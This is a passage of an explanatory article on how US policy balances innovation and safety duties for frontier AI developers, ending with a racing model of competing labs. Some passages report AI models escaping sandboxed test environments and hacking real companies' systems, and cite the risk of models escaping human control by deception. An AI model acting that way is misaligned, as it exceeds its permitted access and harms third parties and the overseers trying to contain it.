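# Innovation versus safety in US policy on frontier AI developers

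## Background: frontier developers, safety duties and the two policy goals

The United States government asks the companies that build the country's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to stay ahead of foreign rivals and to make their systems safe and worthy of public trust. Officials, companies and campaigners often describe these goals as competing for the same time and money. In this innovation-versus-safety framing, AI policy is a choice, or a balance, between faster technical progress and protection from harm. Presidents of both parties have pursued both goals since 2019, mostly through executive orders and voluntary agreements.

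### The companies, and why policy singles them out

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The main US frontier developers are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk).

The group of AI companies that the White House deals with has changed over time. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July Biden convened those four companies along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Duball's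 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia differs from the others because its main business is AI chips. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a report from December, lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.

The fullest official explanation of why these companies are singled out is in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that Biden issued on 30 October 2023 and that is no longer in force. It defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", which are trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts.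 They must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control by deception.

This definition depended on what a model could do, so a model met it even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. One reason for this approach is that safeguards can fail, and someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can run the model and try to remove the safeguards.

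The general capability that makes these models valuable also creates risks. A system good enough at programming to speed up a software company is probably good enough to help find security flaws in someone else's software. This is why the same few firms face demands for both leadership and safety.

Legislators have tended to want a simpler criterion than Biden's, one that a company can check before a model exists. A developer can calculate the amount of computation in advance, but can measure capability only through tests. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Utah bill, HB 286, had the same threshold and kept its heaviest duties for developers earning at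 least $500 million a year. It died in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, because a large model may be harmless and a small one harmful. The revenue test is meant to spare start-ups the cost of compliance.

### Safety, security and trustworthiness

The usual American reference for these words comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. NIST (2023) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, on 26 January of that year. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's third chapter, a trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics:

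- valid and reliable: it does the job its makers intend, and goes on doing it without failure under the expected conditions;
- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorised access and use, and it withstands unexpected events or at least fails gracefully;
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results;
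- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system works and what its output means for the purpose at hand;
- privacy-enhanced: it respects people's control over their identity and data and limits observation of them;
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers look for discrimination and deal with it, though NIST adds that removing bias does not by itself make a system fair.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and connects accountability and transparency to all of them. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and a developer may have to choose between a more accurate model and one that people can interpret. NIST gives no formula for resolving these conflicts and leaves them to the values involved in each case.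 Some of what people describe as a conflict between innovation and safety is therefore a conflict within trustworthiness, because NIST's list includes privacy as well as the accuracy that any developer wants for commercial reasons.

Safety and security are harder to separate in practice than in theory. It is a security failure if a foreign agency copies a model's weights, and a safety failure if a model controlling machinery injures a worker. Misuse is harder to classify, such as when a customer with a valid account uses a model to plan a biological attack. NIST discusses abuse and misuse under resilience, and Biden's order placed biotechnology and cybersecurity among "security risks", while many researchers would call the whole subject AI safety.

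The word "safety" has also become politically charged. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 recommended removing misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework, which NIST is now revising. The same year, the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Counting uses of the word "safety" is therefore a poor way to measure policy. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that the White House described in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The title uses "security" where Biden would probably have used "safety".

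### Four grades of obligation

A safety duty is anything that others expect a developer to do to prevent harm from its models. The expectation can be very weak or very strong, and two sides cannot resolve a dispute about whether safety duties slow innovation if one means a pledge and the other means a law.

A moral appeal is the weakest kind. An official tells companies that they ought to behave responsibly, but nobody can enforce it. For example, the White House said the purpose of the May 2023 meeting was to "underscore their responsibility". A company that ignores such an appeal risks some of its reputation and perhaps a less favorable reception when it next wants something from the government.

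In a public pledge, a company states what it will do, so outsiders can compare its conduct with its words. The eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023, and later from nine more, are public pledges. Journalists, customers, investors and employees do most of the enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, can in principle pursue a company whose public promises deceive its customers, but the pledge carries no penalty of its own. The Accord is also a public pledge. Mascellino (2026) called it voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the phrase "morally binding" in Duball's headline does not mean that anyone can compel a signatory to comply.

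The buyer enforces the conditions of a contract and can refuse the product, stop paying or sue. Trump's Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), is not a contract and binds agencies rather than developers, but it shows how such conditions can arise. Its principles apply to the AI that agencies buy as well as the AI they build. Each agency had to make an inventory of its AI uses and, within 120 days of finishing it, plan how to bring each non-conforming application into line or retire it. The order therefore gives a developer a reason to meet the standard only if the developer wants to sell to agencies. It also exempts defence and national security systems, research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

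A statute applies whether or not the company has promised or sold anything. Depending on its text, a regulator, an attorney general or a private person can take the company to court. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is one example, though it mainly targeted AI used in high-stakes decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than frontier models as such. Lawmakers can also replace a statute. xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the act, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. EPIC, a privacy group, complains that the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

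Executive orders don't fit on this scale, because a president uses them to instruct agencies. They reach companies only through powers the agencies already hold or contracts they sign. They are also easy to undo. Three days after returning to office, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which revoked earlier AI policies that he regarded as obstacles to innovation.

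### The two goals before ChatGPT

US officials were asking for safety alongside leadership in AI more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 11 February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which set up a federal strategy called the American AI Initiative. Most of the order concerns leadership: research breakthroughs, a trained workforce, open markets for American firms, and keeping critical technology away from adversaries. But one of its five principles was to develop technical standards and "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies". Another was to foster public trust and protect civil liberties and privacy "in order to fully realize the potential" of AI. On this reasoning, trust is a means to wider use of AI, and so to leadership.

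Trump assigned tasks for both halves. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, had 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI in ways that advanced innovation while upholding civil liberties, privacy and American values. It also had to publish a draft for comment, to help ensure public trust. NIST had the same 180 days to plan federal work on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". The federal government was therefore using the vocabulary of NIST's 2023 framework four years before its release.

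In Executive Order 13960, which followed on 3 December 2020, Trump explicitly linked adoption to trust, stating that the acceptance of AI "will depend significantly on public trust". He gave civilian agencies nine principles. Their AI had to be lawful and respectful of the nation's values; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. The second principle set a balancing test, under which agencies were to look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". Most of NIST's later characteristics are recognisable in these principles, but privacy and fairness are covered only by the requirement to obey the law on privacy and civil rights.

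The two orders placed duties on federal agencies but did not require any company to test a model before release. The harms they addressed were mostly unreliable software, hostile manipulation of systems, and intrusions on privacy and civil liberties. By October 2023, Biden was writing about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, with the developers of the largest models in mind. US policy has long paired the two goals, but the safety concerns have changed a good deal.

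Trump has not disowned his first-term approach to AI. When he discarded his predecessor's policies in January 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) presented his new order as building on his 2019 and 2020 orders, including their emphasis on public trust.

People who set innovation beside safety can mean any of three things by it:

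- A trade-off: more protection means slower progress, as Trump implied in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) when he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".
- A complement: protection speeds progress up, because people and firms adopt what they trust, which is the reasoning of the 2019 and 2020 orders.
- A false choice: the country can have both because neither has to come at the other's expense, a view close to that of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, whose members, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, want to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

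Most of the federal steps since 2019 have come from the executive branch. The only congressional action in the chronology below is a Senate vote, which Broadband Breakfast reported. The deadlines at the end come from CNA's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | Trump signs Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI. |
| 3 December 2020 | Trump signs Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in federal agencies. |
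| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make eight voluntary commitments at the White House. |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and revokes earlier AI policies. |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. |
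| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an executive order on AI innovation and security. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six company leaders sign the Accord. |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and the Accord's signatories set deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. |

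## The arguments officials give for asking for both

American officials have given four main reasons for thinking that safety duties help the country lead in AI: people adopt what they trust, the leading country writes the world's rules, an unsafe model is a security vulnerability, and a serious accident would cause a backlash that would end that lead. Officials who put speed first answer that duties burden American developers and help China. Politicians often combine these arguments in one speech or order, but they rest on different facts, and some support only a few kinds of duty.

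### People adopt what they trust

In his orders of 2019 and 2020, Trump treated public trust as a means to wider use of AI. In June 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, based a plan for legislation on the same idea. He called it the SAFE Innovation framework, for security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability. Schumer made innovation the guiding aim, but he warned that AI's development would slow or even stop if people did not believe it could proceed safely. Four months later Biden similarly opened Executive Order 14110 by saying that the country had to reduce AI's risks to get its benefits.

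Step by step, the argument is:

1. A country gains from AI when people and organisations use it, so leadership depends on adoption as well as invention.
2. People will use AI widely only if they trust it.
3. Safety duties make people trust it more than they otherwise would.
4. Safety duties therefore help the country lead.

Some companies make this argument too. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes Microsoft's advice to the White House that broad adoption requires trust in how the technology performs and in organisations' ability to deploy it successfully.

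The argument's doubtful step is the claim that imposing duties on developers builds trust. A year of using a chatbot without mishap may do more for a customer's trust than any audit. People also use technology they distrust, especially when an employer has installed it. A buyer's worries may also have little to do with the worst dangers. A hospital choosing software to schedule operations wants to know whether it makes mistakes or leaks patients' records, and probably won't ask whether the underlying model would help someone design a pathogen. The argument therefore supports duties about reliability and privacy better than duties about rare catastrophes, unless catastrophe seems likely enough to frighten ordinary buyers.

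### The leading country writes the rules

Biden wrote in Executive Order 14110 that leadership means building safeguards and promoting them abroad as well as advancing the technology. Schumer argued that if Americans did not set the norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party might get ahead and set them instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set them, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer.

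The argument has two premises: countries tend to adopt their technology supplier's standards, and the United States would write better standards than China. If both are true, anyone who wants AI to be safe worldwide has a reason to want the United States to lead. This reverses the argument from trust, in which safety is a means to leadership.

The argument works only if the leading country also writes some rules. If it has few, it exports products with whatever safeguards their makers chose to build in. Schumer accepted that rules were needed and wanted Congress to legislate. Bessent's sentence is only about who sets the standard, so it is equally compatible with adding rules and removing them.

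A country may also not need the best technology to influence the rules. The European Union has few leading internet companies, yet legislators in many countries borrowed from its data-protection law, partly because foreign firms that wanted European customers had to follow it anyway. A large market can give a government this influence, and America would still have a large market if its lead over China shrank by a few months.

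### An unsafe model is a security hole

Trump was interested in this argument before his second term. In June 2024, when OpenAI executives showed him an early version of Sora, the company's video generator, he asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on 2 June 2026, Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". The order made it US policy to harden computer systems against external threats and to protect American inventions from theft by adversaries.

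Officials argue that frontier models are useful to attackers, that attackers can get access to them by stealing them, downloading them or opening an account, and that American systems are easy to attack. They conclude that a developer protects the country when it tests its models for dangerous abilities and guards their weights.

In *The End of the AI Binary* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, collects evidence that frontier models are useful to attackers and that American systems are easy to attack. He cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that an attacker with little skill could use Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Both companies withheld general access to these models. Frazier also cites a Defense Department inspector general, who found in 2025 that the Navy had made little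 progress in fixing its cybersecurity weaknesses. He also cites an estimate that private owners hold 50 to 85 percent of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, often with old software that nobody can update.

Theft affects the lead more directly. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to slow the training of frontier models there. A thief who copies a trained model's weights gets the model without needing the chips used to train it. According to Carvão and colleagues, Anthropic warned the White House in 2025 that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime".

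This argument is the easiest of the four to defend because it doesn't depend on a theory of public trust or a belief that AI will escape human control. It is also narrow. It supports requiring developers to guard model weights and test for hacking or weapons skills, but gives almost no support for rules on fairness or explainability.

It can also support moving quickly, because defenders of computer systems need good models as much as attackers do. In the June order, Trump promised to deploy "the best and most secure technology" rapidly against threats. A delay before release improves security only if defenders use the time, for example to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Frazier would accept such a delay because, he argues, the public needs working hospitals, dams and banks but has no immediate need for highly sophisticated hacking tools.

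### A serious accident would bring a backlash

Schumer came close to this argument when he said that fear could prevent the country from moving forward. Frazier, who states it more fully, thinks public hostility to AI will grow if people see officials "knowingly bypassing safeguards", and that developers need a social licence to operate, meaning continued public tolerance of what they do.

The full argument weighs what safety duties cost the industry now against what a disaster would cost it later. After a disaster, legislators would write harsher rules in a hurry, and customers and investors might leave as well. If the duties make a disaster much less likely, they protect the American lead at a comparatively small cost. The usual comparison is with nuclear power, which many Americans turned against after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the accident explains less of the industry's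 decline than people tend to remember, because utilities were already cancelling reactors before it.

The argument that safety duties protect the American lead holds only if the duties prevent the accidents that would cause a backlash, and if the backlash would fall harder on American developers than on Chinese ones. An accident in California might frighten every government, including China's, and leave the American lead unchanged, while one in Shanghai might lengthen it.

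The events of 2026 are some evidence that AI incidents don't quickly cause a political backlash. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped secure test environments and hacked other companies' systems. People inside the industry called for a slowdown, but Trump kept to what The Straits Times called a hands-off approach. Nobody died in these incidents, though, and the argument is about worse ones. Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said it might take AI "killing people" before anyone tried to curb it. If he is right, rules will stay weak after mild incidents but could suddenly become very strong after a severe one, which is roughly what people who make this argument fear.

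### Going fast and shipping only what is ready

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, supports both goals and denies that they conflict. He is not an official, but Trump listens to him. In September 2026 he told CBS that America should develop AI "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", and that companies should never ship products that are unsafe or not ready, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*. Other industry leaders had warned before the interview that it might be necessary to pull back, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026).

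Huang treats safety as part of finishing the product, just as brakes are part of building a car. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks safety work is always a separate cost, but it holds only if the danger begins when the product ships and tests can show when it is ready.

Recent incidents suggest that AI models can be dangerous before they ship. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken out of a virtual sandbox and hacked a private company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, but said the model stopped once it recognised that they were real. Yeni Şafak reported this in the same article as Huang's remarks. A rule about what to ship would not have prevented these incidents, because the developers were still testing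 the models when they happened.

Huang has not been entirely consistent, either. In August he said that AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Someone could hold both views, but Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so a general slowdown would hurt it more than most companies.

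### Duties burden the leader and help China

Trump set out the speed-first position in Executive Order 14179 of January 2025. He made it policy to sustain America's global dominance in AI and moved to revoke policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Action Plan, released in July, describes a race for "global dominance" in its first line and calls for freeing private companies from red tape.

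David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the argument in its most compact form. He said that DeepSeek's R1, a strong Chinese model that appeared on the day Trump took office, had shown how close the race was. Biden's order, in his view, had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, as Transformer reports. Fully stated, the argument has five premises:

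1. The US and China are competing for something that it would be very bad to lose.
2. Safety duties take time and money that developers would otherwise spend on better models.
3. American duties do not bind Chinese developers.
4. The American lead is small enough for the lost time to matter.
5. Losing the lead would do more harm than the duties would prevent.

It follows that the government should impose as few duties as it can. The argument is valid, and each premise has some support. American law does not apply to most Chinese developers, although China has required companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator since 2023. The American lead may also be small. According to The Straits Times, officials worry about weakening an advantage that newer Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI now challenge.

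The argument is much stronger against some duties than against others. Publishing a safety document is a small burden for a large developer, while a year-long licensing process could make it lose its lead. Vance warned against "excessive" regulation, and in the June 2026 order Trump refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome" rules. Hardly anyone favours such rules, so these phrases don't specify which duties a frontier developer could bear.

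Most of the disagreement is about whether losing the lead would do more harm than the duties prevent. In September 2026 reporters asked Trump whether the pace of AI progress concerned him. He said it did not, and that he worried about being "put in a very bad position" if America failed to win, the Los Angeles Times reported. He said of dangerous systems, "We'll always have something to stop them." If he is right, speed is clearly the better choice, because officials can deal with problems as they arise. If some failures are irreversible, or happen too fast for anyone to intervene, the duties may prevent more harm than losing the lead would cause. Trump gave no reason for thinking that a way to stop dangerous systems would always exist, and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been reporting troubling behaviour in their models that summer.

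Vance also argued in Paris that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Large firms can afford lawyers and auditors that start-ups can't. Venture capital firms told the White House much the same in 2025. True Ventures called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups", and Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish actual misuse and avoid rules based on speculation. This is a serious objection to duties that apply to everyone, but a weaker one to duties that apply only to the few firms able to train frontier models, since those firms are the incumbents.

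By late September 2026 the administration still spoke mainly of putting speed first. Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" isolated the White House internationally and contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. On the day he signed the Accord with AI companies, Trump said "we do not surrender to fears" about technology and called self-regulation the most appropriate approach (Huo, 2026, *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*). The same day, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

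Officials disagreed privately. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system, and he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, often pushed for more government scrutiny, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Sacks, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta urged light regulation. The June order praises deregulation and then warns about security, so it reads like a compromise between the two groups. The administration has also continued to seek safety through agreements with companies. In December, the companies in the Accord agreed to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the year, CNA reported.

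### Who gains from the framing

Some critics do not accept these arguments as they stand because they think lobbying created the choice between innovation and safety. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, bases its case on how quickly companies changed their positions. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Congress that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later his company was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers for a narrow class of models. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for California's "innovation economy", and he vetoed the bill. AI Now says this fight "opened the floodgates" for presenting regulation as opposed to innovation.

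AI Now says the shift began under Biden and involved both parties. It cites an October 2024 speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the government as an enabler of frontier developers in the contest with China. AI Now also argues that attention to far-off existential risks drew policymakers away from harms that AI was already causing and brought government closer to industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies.

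Transformer traces how companies have used China as an argument. In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data. As early as 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch for government money.

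This is good evidence that the race story is useful to companies, and a reason to discount it when the person telling it profits from it. But the story could still be true even if companies gain from it. The companies also don't all want fewer rules. Anthropic cites China to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Politicians used the race to justify export controls, which are among the heaviest regulations the industry faces.

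Officials' own financial interests raise a similar problem. The Hindustan Times reported that some administration officials privately looked into whether Sacks, a venture capitalist, could profit by blocking regulation. Ethics officials had required his firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings. That affects how much weight to give his advice, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about DeepSeek.

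### Is there a race?

Transformer argues more broadly, mostly from Chinese plans and spending, that American officials have misread China's aims. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and an ageing society. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese developers that do talk about AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several well-known Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach of training ever larger language models and think general AI needs a body that acts in the physical world.

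Those who believe in the rivalry can point to China's State Council, which in 2017 announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. A US commission on AI and national security, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded in 2021 that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns that China could surpass the US economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because American export controls have kept Chinese companies short of chips, and China's talk of efficiency may reflect the same shortage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, attributes China's different priorities partly to constraints on the industry and partly to government policy.

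Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also supported think tanks that shaped Biden's policy of restricting chip exports to China, and once gave $30 million to OpenAI.

Specifying what the race is for resolves much of the dispute. The case for speed is strongest if the goal is to build AGI first and gain a permanent military advantage, because a few months could decide the outcome. Transformer's evidence weakens this argument most, because Beijing does not seem to be organising for that contest. If the goal is market share, the rivalry is plainly real, because companies in both countries want the world to use their models. Sacks has defined winning this way, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". But delaying a model's release by some weeks matters much less in a contest for customers, and foreign customers may also want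 trustworthy products.

Some officials have appealed to the urgency of the AGI race while doubting that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An administration that agrees with him has to argue for speed on commercial or ordinary military grounds, which are weaker grounds for refusing a short safety review. Trump now calls AI "super intelligence", but he explained the name as better branding because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, so it does not show what he believes about AGI.

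Belief in a race can also help create one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that reaction is common, officials who describe a race to dominance make Chinese restraint less likely, and then cite its absence as a reason to hurry.

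### What the public told the White House

The comments on the Action Plan show more broadly who holds which position. The White House asked for them on 6 February 2025, stopped accepting them on 15 March and published 10,068 in April. Carvão and colleagues at Harvard studied them in two ways for a working paper that was not formally reviewed.

The researchers read 45 submissions closely, including 16 from large technology companies, four from venture capital investors and 11 from universities, advocacy associations and think tanks. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to sort the full set by type of sender and assign each comment up to two of six worldviews: accelerationist, responsible-AI advocate, open-AI innovator, safety advocate, public-interest AI and national-security hawk. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave the same sender type about 99% of the time and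 the same worldview about 85% of the time. The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague and corrected a few errors by hand. Of the 9,583 that remained, 16 came from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech (which included investors) and 9,318 from "civil society".

The main differences between industry and civil society were these:

| Subject | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
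| Main concern | American leadership, national security and innovation | Trust, civil liberties, fairness and harm |
| Meaning of safety | A technical property that companies can standardise | A question of who is safe, and who decides |
| Preferred rules | Voluntary standards in proportion to risk | Enforceable audits, public oversight and legal redress |
| State laws | One federal standard that overrides them | Room for states to experiment |

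Industry was divided. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon pressed for speed, and investors opposed regulation most strongly. Microsoft, IBM and Intel talked more about trust and documentation. Anthropic, unlike other developers, wanted the government to require national-security tests if evidence showed that models posed critical risks. Another 463 civil-society comments made few detailed proposals but were deeply hostile to AI, mostly because the writers thought that developers had stolen copyrighted work.

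The close reading is better evidence than the automatic sorting. Agreement between two language models shows that they applied the instructions similarly, but both could be wrong. The categories in the instructions also overlap. The instructions list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but classify comments that stress American leadership in international competition as hawkish. "Civil society" is very broad in the sorted data, where it includes private individuals, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan. Carvão and colleagues call the comments a representative snapshot of American opinion, but people who write to the White House about AI are unlikely to be typical.

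Even so, the argument from trust has supporters on both sides. In their submissions to the White House, Microsoft and civil-society groups said that trust must come before widespread adoption, but the civil-society groups disagreed about what creates trust. Johnson & Johnson, a healthcare company that the team counted as civil society, wanted voluntary standards to speed adoption in medicine. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, wanted bias audits that a court could enforce.

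## How competition presses on a frontier developer

Each company decides how long to test a model and when to release it while several rivals make the same decisions. Officials, however, argue about speed and safety mainly as a matter between countries. Theorists have worked out how rivalry should affect a developer's caution, and the companies' policies, filings and pauses in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence to compare with their predictions.

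### A race between two teams

The usual starting point is a short model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main quantities:

- Capability, c: how good a team is at building AI, leaving precautions aside.
- Safety, s: how much precaution the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
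- Lead, Δ: how far the most capable team is ahead of the next one.
- Enmity, e: how much a team minds a rival's win, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability, c, minus its safety, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

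Suppose team A leads team B by Δ, both of them know it, and A chooses safety s. B can let A win. A's AI then works with probability s, so B expects s × (1 − e). Or B can cut its own precautions until it overtakes A. Since A is ahead by Δ, B has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, and because B's safety is also its chance of success, overtaking is worth about s − Δ to B. B therefore leaves A alone as long as

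s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

A wants as much safety as possible without giving B a reason to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If A leads by 0.2 and e = 1, A can set safety no higher than 0.2 without giving B a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e = 0.4, A can raise safety to 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster to 50%. B then gains nothing by overtaking because its expected payoff is 0.3 either way: 0.5 × 0.6 if A wins, and 0.5 − 0.2 if B cuts its precautions to win.

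In the model, the result depends on A's distance from its nearest rival, not on its level of capability. American officials worry most about the lead over China, but Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the top American developers are usually within a few months of each other and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right, a longer lead over China would not by itself make an American developer much more careful, because its closest competitor is another American company. However, the model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards its rivals. A company that would mind losing to a Chinese developer several times as much as losing to an American one might feel more pressure from the Chinese developer, even if it is further behind.

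Extra rivals usually raise the risk of disaster because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two teams. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is public and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the paper's formula, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

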